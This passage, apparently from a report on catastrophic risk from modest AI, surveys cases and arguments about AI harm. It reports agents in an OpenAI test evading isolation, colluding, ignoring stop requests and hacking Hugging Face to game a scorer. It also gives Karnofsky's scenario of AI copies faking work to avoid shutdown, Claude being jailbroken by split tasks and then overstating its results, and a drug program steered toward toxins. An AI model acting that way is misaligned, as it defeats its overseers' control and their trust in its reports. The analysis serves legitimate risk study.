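*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the clearest case of a faulty tool helping attackers. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful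 of successful intrusions.

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from surveying a network to attacking it. In one sequence the company reconstructed, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms and split the work into pieces that each looked harmless.

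Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. For instance, it reported obtaining login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check all its results, and Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The tool was still useful because the group could check its output quickly. Trying a stolen password, for example, takes seconds. The group lost only a little time on each bad lead, and a good one could give it a company's data. An error rate that is acceptable for crime can make a system unfit for honest work, such as choosing treatments in a hospital, where a wrong answer may injure a patient before anyone finds out.

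The case is weaker evidence that AI increases the number of people able to attack. Anthropic describes GTG-1002 as well resourced and professionally coordinated, so its members could probably have broken into networks without Claude, which saved them labor. Anthropic also says that less experienced groups can now potentially mount attacks on this scale. That is a reasonable forecast, but this campaign did not demonstrate it. Anthropic is the only source for the main figures, and because it sells Claude, it has reasons both to play up Claude's abilities and to play down the damage.

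Anthropic defends releasing such models with a version of the dual-use reply, arguing that the abilities the attackers used are also crucial for defense. Its own investigators used Claude extensively to analyze the data from the campaign.

### Grok and sexual images of real people

An image editor needs only modest ability to put a woman in a photograph into a bikini. People with photo-editing software had long been able to do the same, given some skill and an hour or so. In the winter of 2025–26, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, did it for anyone who asked in a public post on X, the social network xAI owned, and published the results there.

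*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), in the *New York Times*, reports that interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Grok had already been making images on request, so much of the increase came from more people wanting to use it. Publicity can therefore quickly raise *M* in the uplift formula.

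Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that researches online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualized, which scales up to about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, from which the CCDH estimated a total of more than 23,000.

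The estimate for images of children is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could widen it. The CCDH's definition of "sexualized" included people in swimwear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that the CCDH did not look at users' prompts, so its count mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures that Grok invented from a description. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats an estimate as a minimum and a broad research category as a legal one.

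Another study supports the general picture. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports that the research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December and found people in "minimal attire" in 53%. Even if only a tenth of the lower estimate of 1.8 million images showed real women who had not consented, that would be 180,000 images in nine days.

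A user in this case needed only a photograph and a sentence, which nearly everyone with an account could supply, and faced nothing like the difficult laboratory steps. The only remaining barrier was whatever restrictions the company placed on Grok. According to reported internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

On January 8, X limited the feature on its network to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images. It later said it would stop Grok's account from making pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's own app and website still let people make sexual images in private.

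The law has moved more slowly. In October 2026 Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, had gathered its evidence but had not yet decided whether X had complied with its duties. An EU ban on AI systems that produce such images took effect on December 2, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The harm is humiliation and abuse on a very large scale, which is serious but not a catastrophe.

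### Russell on autonomous weapons

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that AI systems with modest abilities could also kill very large numbers of people if used as lethal autonomous weapons. Once launched, these weapons choose and attack targets without further human involvement. He thinks science fiction about conscious machines that hate humanity has led officials to dismiss the real problem as distant.

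Russell (2022) writes that such a weapon has to move, perceive its surroundings, make simple tactical decisions and carry something lethal. By 2015, he writes, small aircraft could fly in formation through windows, and the software in self-driving cars could follow people and vehicles on video. Campaigners for a ban nevertheless thought the weapons were 20 to 30 years away, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops".

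Russell also thinks a weapon is easier to design than a self-driving car, because a car must not make mistakes, while a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough for an army. If an attacker sends three such weapons and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. But the failures may not be independent, since every copy runs the same software. In the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of a House of Lords hearing, Russell described how small changes to an object can fool a recognition program into taking a toy turtle for a rifle. A defender who found such a trick might be able to defeat a whole swarm with it.

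The danger in Russell's argument comes mainly from the number of weapons that a few people could launch. An attack with 10,000 piloted drones takes thousands of people who are willing to kill. Autonomous weapons don't need individual supervision, so one person or a small group can launch as many as they can afford. Russell told Crowder (2017) that they become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want". The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) calls this property scalability, and ranks it above any superiority in combat as the weapons' main strategic effect. Nuclear weapons are scalable too, but Russell expects autonomous weapons to spread as small arms do. He told the committee that around 100 million AK-47 rifles are in non-government hands.

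Governments that favor the weapons say that better targeting would protect civilians. Russell replies that this is true only if armies use them the way they use piloted drones today. If more parties use them, more often and against different targets, civilian deaths could rise even as accuracy improves. He says the claim that the weapons protect soldiers is likewise true only until the enemy has them too.

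The mass attack remains a projection, and Russell calls part of it speculative. To show that autonomous weapons are already in use, he cites, among other evidence, a UN report that Turkish-made Kargu drones hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. In 2023 Turkey's ambassador denied that the Kargu was autonomous or that anyone had claimed it was, but Russell had kept copies of advertisements describing it as autonomous. He also told the committee that these weapons had arrived more slowly than most AI researchers expected, partly because militaries were cautious about breaking the laws of war. In Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?* he expects people to invent countermeasures, such as swarms of defending drones, but doubts that anyone should want to find out whether they work.

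### Was it available anyway?

The definition of uplift counts only what a person gains over other tools, so it already allows for a common objection to warnings about misuse. The objection is that textbooks, forums and free software already hold what a chatbot trained on public text can offer, so withholding the chatbot protects nobody.

The trial by Hong and colleagues tests this point directly. The control group had only the internet, and its members completed the central tasks about as often as the people with language models. This supports the objection for novices using the models of mid-2025. But the language-model group had access to the same websites and still did better at growing cells, or at least did it faster. Access to secret information is unlikely to explain that gain. More likely, the models helped people find the relevant facts and apply them in the right order, which people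 may not manage with websites alone.

GTG-1002 fits the objection's premise but not its conclusion. Anthropic says the campaign relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, which anyone could have downloaded. But Claude ran those tools against many targets at once, at several operations per second, which the tools don't do by themselves.

Websites and apps for undressing people in photographs existed before Grok could do it. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked sexual material, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok posted 1.8 million sexualized images in nine days, or about 43,000 every five hours. The two counts are not equivalent, because a video takes more effort than a picture, and some of Grok's users would have gone elsewhere if it had refused. But the fourteenfold rise in Grok's images within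 days suggests that many people did this because it had become free, easy and public. Imran Ahmed, who runs the CCDH, said that earlier tools "never had the distribution, ease of use or the integration" of Grok.

The objection is weakest when a model produces something new, such as a software flaw that nobody had found before. It is stronger as a prediction that if one company refuses to supply an ability, another soon will. Russell accepts this for weapons software. He told the Lords committee that trying to contain its spread is probably futile, and he would ban the physical weapons instead. He said a group that converts a few civilian drones gains little from autonomy, because human pilots will be more effective for the foreseeable future. The danger requires mass production, and a factory making millions of weapons is hard to hide.

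He proposes putting the control at a step that software cannot perform. In biology, one such step is obtaining the materials. Participants in the trial received them, but companies that screen DNA orders can refuse to supply them.

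## Harm from many systems acting together

Whoever launches a swarm of autonomous weapons intends the killing, but programs can also do harm together when nobody intends it and none of them has malfunctioned. A simple hypothetical example involves pricing.

Suppose two shops sell the same battery, which costs each of them $1. A hundred customers a day buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal, and none will pay more than $3. If the shops compete, the price falls to about $1 and neither makes much money. Now suppose each owner lets a program set the price by a fixed rule, which is to charge $3 but drop to $1 for the next ten days if the other shop charges less. Each shop then earns 50 × $2, or $100 a day. A shop that cut its price to $2.90 would get every customer and earn $190 that day, but nothing for the next ten. It would have earned $1,100 over the same eleven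 days by keeping its price at $3. Neither shop has a reason to cut its price, so the customers together pay about $200 a day more than they would if the shops competed.

The owners never agreed to anything and may never have spoken to each other. A program that learns to set prices by trial and error could settle on a similar rule because the rule is profitable, and its owner might not notice. Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms, so this kind of overcharging could be hard to punish.

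The arithmetic shows that this outcome is possible, but not how common it is among real shops. Checking each program separately may not be enough, because either one would be harmless next to a competitor that kept undercutting it. The harm comes from how the two programs interact, and neither needs any unusual ability. Writers on AI risk have applied this idea to much larger harms, in which huge numbers of copies of an AI system work together or many ordinary systems slowly weaken a society.

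### Hundreds of millions of copies

In his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no more capable than people could still defeat humanity because there could be so many of them. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

He imagines a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Creating such a system, which developers call training, takes far more computing than running one copy of it afterward. Whoever trains it therefore already has enough computing power to run a great many copies. Karnofsky puts numbers on this by adapting a report by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that each running copy uses 10¹⁴ a second. The computing spent on training could then run copies for a total of

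10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or a little over 300 million years. That is enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year each. They would outnumber the employees of Intel or Google by more than 1,000 to one, and would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies depends on the ratio of the computing used for training to the computing needed to run each copy, and both amounts are uncertain. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would be about 30 million copies, and if training needed ten times as much, there would be about 3 billion. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes only a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate, which favors his conclusion. But he says that using her central assumptions throughout would give a higher number than his, since his figures fit a future in which such AI arrives early, around 2036. If the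 developer did all the training in 100 days, it would need more machines, and those machines could run over a billion copies at once.

These copies could add to their number by earning money to rent more computers, or by finding ways to run more copies on the same ones. Karnofsky suggests that each might have the skills of an unusually well-paid person, such as a scientist, a software engineer or a trader. A single copy could therefore be very good and still count as a modest system, while the whole population could do far more than any group of people working for one company.

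This answers Grace's argument about the Manhattan Project while accepting its premise that one more mind of human ability adds one person's work. On that premise, 300 million copies add the work of 3,000 Manhattan Projects, each with a hundred thousand people. The comparison overstates what the copies could do, because many projects have to wait for materials, experiments or construction, which extra minds cannot speed up by much.

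The need for physical work is also the main practical difficulty with Karnofsky's scenario. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, argues that an AI seeking power would need either human help or many general-purpose robots, unless it had extremely advanced nanotechnology. The essay questions whether anyone can engineer very good robots without trial and error and on-site experts. Even so, it describes Karnofsky's account as more detailed and plausible than those of earlier decades.

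Karnofsky answers that people would provide much of what the copies need. Companies would put them to work throughout the economy for profit, perhaps in control of robots and weapons. If people then tried to shut them down, the copies could recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or make it look as though they were still doing their jobs. He admits that these steps are speculative, but in his account the danger depends heavily on what the copies can access. A society that kept such systems away from weapons and factories would be harder to defeat, though he thinks even one escaped copy could gradually acquire computers and multiply.

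### Why would the copies cooperate?

In the essay, Karnofsky asks readers to assume that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason", and he deliberately leaves the reason for later. He therefore argues only that if hundreds of millions of such systems coordinated against people, the systems could win.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the systems would act together. One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI systems, which will keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power is no help if the systems side with one another against humans. That is true, but it only restates the assumption. If the systems pursued different goals, or if most of them stayed loyal to their operators, they would not act as a single force, however many there were.

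Krakovna gives reasons a general AI system might act against people's wishes. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more computers, so systems with very different goals could all seek them. Designers might also leave something important out of the goal they specify. A self-driving car asked to reach the airport as fast as possible may ignore speed limits and pedestrians if its goal leaves them out. Teaching the system what people value may not be enough, because a system could understand a goal without adopting it. People understand that evolution shaped them to survive and reproduce, yet they eat sugar that harms them.

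These reasons support the idea that a single system might act against its operators more than the idea that millions of systems would do so together. Two systems that both need computers might fight over them. Copies of one model are more likely to cooperate, because they had the same training and may share any fault it produced. Karnofsky's scenario is therefore more plausible for a huge number of copies of one model than for a mixture of rival systems.

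Krakovna also thinks researchers should keep a system close to general intelligence off the internet, but expects many to skip such precautions because they are inconvenient. She and Karnofsky are both writing about general systems, so neither contradicts Transformer's view that loss of control requires AGI, although both say it does not require anything far beyond human ability.

### The Hugging Face incident

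In July 2026, a group of AI agents (running copies of a model that work through tasks on their own) coordinated against their operator's wishes. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around those controls, passed messages through an internal service and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

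Much of the trouble began with tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents that could not solve their tasks kept trying, and many turned to cheating.

Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These agents seem to have been looking mainly for information about the automated scorer, to trick it into passing them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to get around,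 so the attack did not improve their scores.

METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to that agent.

OpenAI reports that agents interfered with one another's work and sometimes ignored requests to stop. They also adopted other agents' goals without consistently questioning them. In one case, an agent paused after noting that it should not harm an outside company's systems. Another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. An individual agent's caution may therefore be a weak safeguard when agents work together.

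The investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and so many long records to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR says the report discloses any omission important to its conclusions. Small differences in the counts would hardly matter, because even if only half as many agents had taken part, hundreds of systems that OpenAI meant to keep apart would still have worked together.

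The incident makes Karnofsky's assumption about coordination easier to believe, because no one told these agents to cooperate and many had separate tasks. But OpenAI thinks the behavior grew out of other training in which it had allowed agents to work together, so AI systems in general may be less inclined to cooperate than the incident suggests. The agents were also trying to pass a test, which is very different from trying to overthrow humanity.

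It was a limited loss of control. The agents acted against OpenAI's wishes from July 8, when they rebuilt their means of communication after an earlier repair, until July 19, when the company began stopping the test runs. The main problem over those eleven days was that the people responsible did not know what was happening; once OpenAI knew, it could stop the test runs.

Some parts of the incident are better evidence about modest systems than others. Breaking into Hugging Face took skill, including finding and combining previously unknown flaws. OpenAI calls the model that did most of it "highly capable" and had run it with fewer safeguards than it uses for public products. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted by the security news site CyberScoop, the company had also trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. A weaker model with the same access would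 probably have failed to get in.

Leaving messages takes much less skill. The first one OpenAI found dates from May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking the others for a missing file. A fairly weak model might do the same, and many weak agents could share wrong information or copy one another's bad ideas this way. The incident is therefore strong evidence that a group of AI agents can do what no member could do alone, but weak evidence that mediocre agents could carry out an attack like this one. OpenAI expects many other models, including freely available ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. That would make the danger more common, but it would still come from highly capable systems.

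### How a recommendation program can raise the risk of a pandemic

AI systems with clearly modest abilities can contribute to a catastrophe indirectly. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) look at AI that already existed or that developers were clearly on the way to building. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor" for something that may not itself threaten humanity's long-term future, but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. The standard example is a war between great powers, which could lead countries to use nuclear or biological weapons.

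One of their causal chains starts with the programs that choose what people see on social media:

1. Companies earn money from advertising, so they tune these programs to hold people's attention.
2. Posts that make people angry hold attention well, and the programs show them more often.
3. People become more polarized and more exposed to false information.
4. They lose trust in governments and health authorities, while their representatives become less willing to compromise.
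5. When a dangerous virus appears, fewer people accept vaccines, masks or quarantine, and the virus does more damage.

AI programs that increase distrust could raise the risk of catastrophe from a pandemic without any knowledge of biology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance this century of a pandemic that could destroy civilization, and a 10% chance that people would fail to contain it. The risk of catastrophe is 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1%. If distrust raises the chance of failure to 15%, the risk rises by half, to 0.15%, even though a pandemic is no more likely. The same distrust could also hinder the response to climate change.

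The weakness of this kind of argument is that every step in the causal chain has to be true, and nobody has measured the whole chain. False claims about covid-19 vaccines certainly spread on social media, but it is harder to say how many people would have refused a vaccine anyway, or how much of a country's polarization comes from its politics and television. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a good case that existing AI can raise the risk of a catastrophe, but they mostly set aside the ways AI could reduce the same risks and do not try to estimate the net effect.

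### Decisive and accumulative risk

In a chain like this, AI weakens people's defenses and something else causes the disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) turns this pattern into a general hypothesis, the accumulative view of AI risk. On this view, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. The trigger may be minor, such as an error in one trading program that might set off automatic responses in others and spread through an already fragile economy. The paper contrasts this with the decisive view, in which an abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligent machine, ends humanity's future.

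Kasirzadeh imagines how this might look in 2040. Faked recordings and personalized propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, AI helps small laboratories make more dangerous pathogens, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each of these problems makes the others harder to solve. For instance, a public that trusts nothing it reads will have trouble agreeing on what to do about unemployment.

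She calls this a thought experiment, so it shows how harms could combine without showing that they will. The outcome depends on whether a society repairs damage as fast as it suffers it. Suppose its ability to withstand shocks starts at 100 points, and it needs at least 40 to survive a severe financial crisis. AI-related harms remove six points a year, while courts, regulators and engineers restore four. After 30 years only 40 points are left, and any later crisis of that size would cause collapse. The same crisis in the first year would have been painful but survivable. If repairs restored six points a year instead, the society would be as strong after 30 years as at the start.

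Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which each emission is minor but the total is dangerous. The comparison fits best where damage lasts. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, but a government can replace a faulty benefits program, and a company can withdraw a chatbot. Lost trust or an entrenched surveillance state may be much harder to undo. The accumulative view therefore needs evidence that each kind of damage occurs and of how long it lasts.

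Her distinction also affects what governments should look for. Safeguards against one runaway machine will not detect a slow decline across banks, elections and newspapers, where no single change looks like the start of a catastrophe.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow route to catastrophe that needs no trigger. In their view, economies, governments and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because of deliberate actions such as voting, striking or boycotting companies. But they think it matters more that these institutions need people. About 60% of US gross domestic product goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. People can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and customers earn their money the same way.

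If AI takes over the work, this connection weakens. A company that employs few people has less to fear from a strike. People without wages buy less, so businesses have less reason to make what those people want. A government that raises its money from taxes on AI profits no longer depends on its citizens' labor and has less reason to represent them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. Citizens might ask the government to protect their jobs, for example, but companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence the government and public opinion. A firm that refuses to automate loses business to one that does. This process can happen without a sudden jump in what AI can do and without any AI system seeking power.

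Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps on payments from the state, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until many cannot afford what they need to live. Kulveit and colleagues regard a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if people stay as well off as they are now, because humanity could no longer choose its own future. Someone who cares mainly about survival and comfort could reasonably deny that relative disempowerment is a catastrophe, but not that absolute disempowerment is one.

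The argument assumes that machines will eventually be more competitive than people in almost every role. A modest system can be more competitive than a skilled worker without being better at the job. Suppose an insurer pays a clerk $50 a case and loses another $2 a case, on average, to the clerk's mistakes. A program costs $1 a case, and its mistakes cost an average of $20. The insurer loses ten times as much to mistakes with the program, but its total cost falls from $52 a case to $21. If customers bear the cost of the mistakes, the insurer has even more reason to switch.

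Modest systems could therefore begin the process and considerably harm the workers they replace, but they are much less likely to complete the process. As long as they fail at many important tasks, companies and governments will need people for those tasks, and these people can still bargain, strike and spend. Total disempowerment is a danger of later systems that leave hardly any such work.

The usual ways of making AI safe do not address this process well. Even if all of a company's systems did exactly what their owners wanted, the owners could still use them to replace people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work would have to go into managing how AI enters society and making sure people can meet their needs.

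### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that would hold it back, such as people noticing problems and responding to them. In their scenarios, society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička thinks history makes this implausible, since people have always shaped how they use new technologies and have often fought over them.

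The criticism is partly fair but overstated, because both accounts include some resistance. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and argue that economic pressure could defeat such efforts. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating harm includes temporary recoveries, and she describes citizens resisting surveillance and the government responding with more of it. The disagreement is about how well resistance would work, which neither side has measured. In the example with 100 points, Jedlička expects people to restore more than four points a year, and perhaps to change course altogether.

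Jedlička does not conclude that the future will be safe. He suggests that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval before any such system exists. This would not require capable AI at all, because people react to what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. For example, if enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail.

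How quickly AI spreads also matters, because institutions that adopt it slowly have more time to write rules and train staff. A hospital that tries a new system in one department for a year can find its faults before the rest of the country depends on it. Krakovna is doubtful about this protection because governments and universities respond slowly and people are bad at coordinating.

Authorities have responded unevenly to harm from automated systems. The EU's ban came within a year of the flood of Grok images, but Michigan's agency ignored an early warning about its fraud-detection software. Both harms were fairly visible and had identifiable victims. A slow loss of trust or bargaining power would be harder to see, and its victims would be harder to identify.

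Karnofsky fears very large AI populations but doubts that slower harms threaten civilization. In the Cold Takes essay, he calls mass unemployment, propaganda and similar problems real concerns, but says that if they were the worst AI could do, he would probably still be working to help people in poor countries. He argues that civilization has survived world wars and enormous changes in how people live and communicate without seeming to come very close to collapse.

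Kulveit and colleagues answer the argument from history by noting that even the cruelest past societies depended on human labor. People therefore kept some influence, and a society that failed to meet their basic needs would eventually collapse. A society run by machines might not have that limit. Past resilience is therefore poor evidence about AI that can do nearly all human work, but better evidence about modest systems, because a society that uses them still depends on people.

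## The reply that a technology able to harm is able to help

People use the dual-use reply to defend three claims: that an ability which can do harm can also do good, that defenders can turn it against attackers, and that slowing AI would leave people exposed to other disasters. Someone can accept one of these and reject the others.

### Benefits, defense and delay

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe agree that AI could also bring benefits. They expect both the danger and the benefits to come from AI becoming extremely powerful, and they think people will get the benefits only if they can build systems that do what people intend. In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, a December 2024 essay in Platformer, the technology journalist Casey Newton similarly expects AI to change human life, perhaps radically, and to make both great benefits and great harm possible. So the reply that AI can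 also help does not, by itself, answer the warning. A doctor can say without contradiction that a drug cures most patients and kills one in fifty.

The claim about defense is a real answer because, if it is true, the benefits include a way of dealing with the harm. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the claim in a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. Anthropic made a version of it after spies used Claude.

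A stronger claim is that delaying AI is itself dangerous. If AI would help prevent pandemics, for example, then every year without it carries a risk that people could have avoided. Andreessen comes close to this claim when he calls the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation" and says it could bring new medicines and ways to solve climate change. The claim depends on whether AI would remove more risk each year than haste would add, and both amounts are hard to estimate.

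Andreessen's example of fire shows why the three claims need separate evidence. Fire can burn down a city, but it also heats homes, so the claim about benefits is plainly true. The claim about defense is mostly false, because although foresters burn strips of land to stop wildfires, towns protect themselves mainly with water, alarms and building rules. As for delay, a town that waits for a fire brigade before installing furnaces will have colder homes in the meantime, and whether the wait is worthwhile depends on the town.

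### Andreessen's argument for defense

Andreessen discusses five fears: that AI will kill everyone, that its output will ruin society, that it will take all the jobs, that it will cause crippling inequality, and that it will help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four and accepts the last. His argument about misuse runs:

1. AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm.
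2. A ban cannot prevent this, because AI is mathematics and code, and only a totalitarian world government could suppress it.
3. Nearly all the harmful uses are already crimes, so the authorities can prevent or prosecute them under existing law.
4. The abilities that make AI dangerous in the wrong hands also make it powerful in the hands of people whose job is to protect others.
5. Conclusion: if the effort now going into banning AI went into using it for defense, the world would be much safer than it is today.

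The step about banning AI is more convincing for finished models, which anyone with a copy can pass on, than for training the largest new ones, which takes computing that few organizations can afford. The step about existing law has exceptions. Pricing programs that keep prices high without an agreement between their owners may be legal, and EU lawmakers thought they needed a specific ban on systems that make sexual images of real people. Andreessen allows for such exceptions, since he would ban any new harmful use that came up.

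His main example does not support the important step in his argument, the one about shared abilities. To deal with faked videos, he proposes systems that let people verify real recordings with cryptographic signatures, which show who made a file and whether anyone has changed it. These signatures may be a good defense, but they don't use the ability to generate or recognize images, so the protection would come from a different technology. The other areas he names, such as cyberdefense and biological defense, fit his argument better, although protection can be harder than attack even when both sides have the same AI.

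The five fears he lists do not include a system failing at a job someone relied on it to do. He argues that AI has no goals and is no more alive than a toaster, so it will not decide to kill people. That may answer fears of a robot uprising, but it doesn't address errors. Michigan's fraud software had no goals either, and its errors still harmed people, just as a faulty toaster can burn down a house.

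### A drug-design program run in reverse

In 2020, the organizers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that looks for drugs for rare and infectious diseases, to speak about how people might misuse drug-design software. The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them by their predicted effects. The company normally used toxicity data to avoid dangerous side effects, but for the talk, its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, had the program look for toxic molecules instead.

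Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the program listed 40,000 candidates in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. The list included known chemical weapons and many new molecules it predicted would be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. Urbina, who published the case with his colleagues in 2022, said the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

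This is an unusually clear example of dual use, because the researchers changed what the program searched for without changing its abilities. But the work stayed on the computer, since Ekins and Urbina were uneasy about having run the program at all and decided not to narrow down the list or test anything on it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense specialist at George Mason University, told the magazine that people in past weapons programs had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory was not possible in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that such lists could still speed up weapons production.

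The benefits of this kind of software were also largely unproven. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* (Van den Broek, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that generative AI had "yet to demonstrate clear and consistent value" in finding new drugs. The programs propose molecules that chemists cannot easily make, and their predictions are often inaccurate for molecules unlike those already studied. A program can also exploit flaws in its scoring and give a useless molecule a high score.

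These weaknesses affect predictions about poisons as well as medicines. If a high score is poor evidence that a molecule will work as a drug, a high toxicity score is also doubtful, at least for the new molecules. The 40,000 entries were therefore guesses of uneven quality.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026), a newer review, covers cancer proteins that chemists long considered impossible to target. It reports that the first molecules designed with generative AI have reached clinical trials, but that AI has not yet reduced the failure rate of drugs in those trials. For the four proteins the review examines in detail, older methods were decisive in producing the approved or clinically successful drugs, and generative AI had not contributed to any of them.

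The case supports the claim about benefits only conditionally. If these programs become good enough to design medicines that work, they will probably be good enough to design poisons that work. The case gives little support to the claim about defense. A government might use such a list to choose which substances to prepare for, but it would not know where to begin with 40,000 untested candidates. For protection, Ekins and his coauthors suggested releasing capable systems only to chosen users, who would first join a waiting list and prove their credentials. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought that regulation might be premature before anyone had shown that the technology makes weapons easier to develop.

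### Breast screening in Sweden

Researchers have measured real-world benefits from some modest AI systems. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in medical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomized trials. The largest breast-screening trial it describes is MASAI, in Sweden.

In the Swedish program, two radiologists normally read each breast X-ray. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's full results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the usual double reading or AI-supported reading. The AI program rated how suspicious each examination looked, sent some examinations to one radiologist and others to two, and marked places that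 deserved attention.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI system if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the system narrowly passed.

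A press release on the trial, published by ecancer as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, says the system reduces the rate of later diagnoses by 12%. That is the trial's best estimate, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial showed that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

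Other results were clearly favorable. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading by 44.2%.

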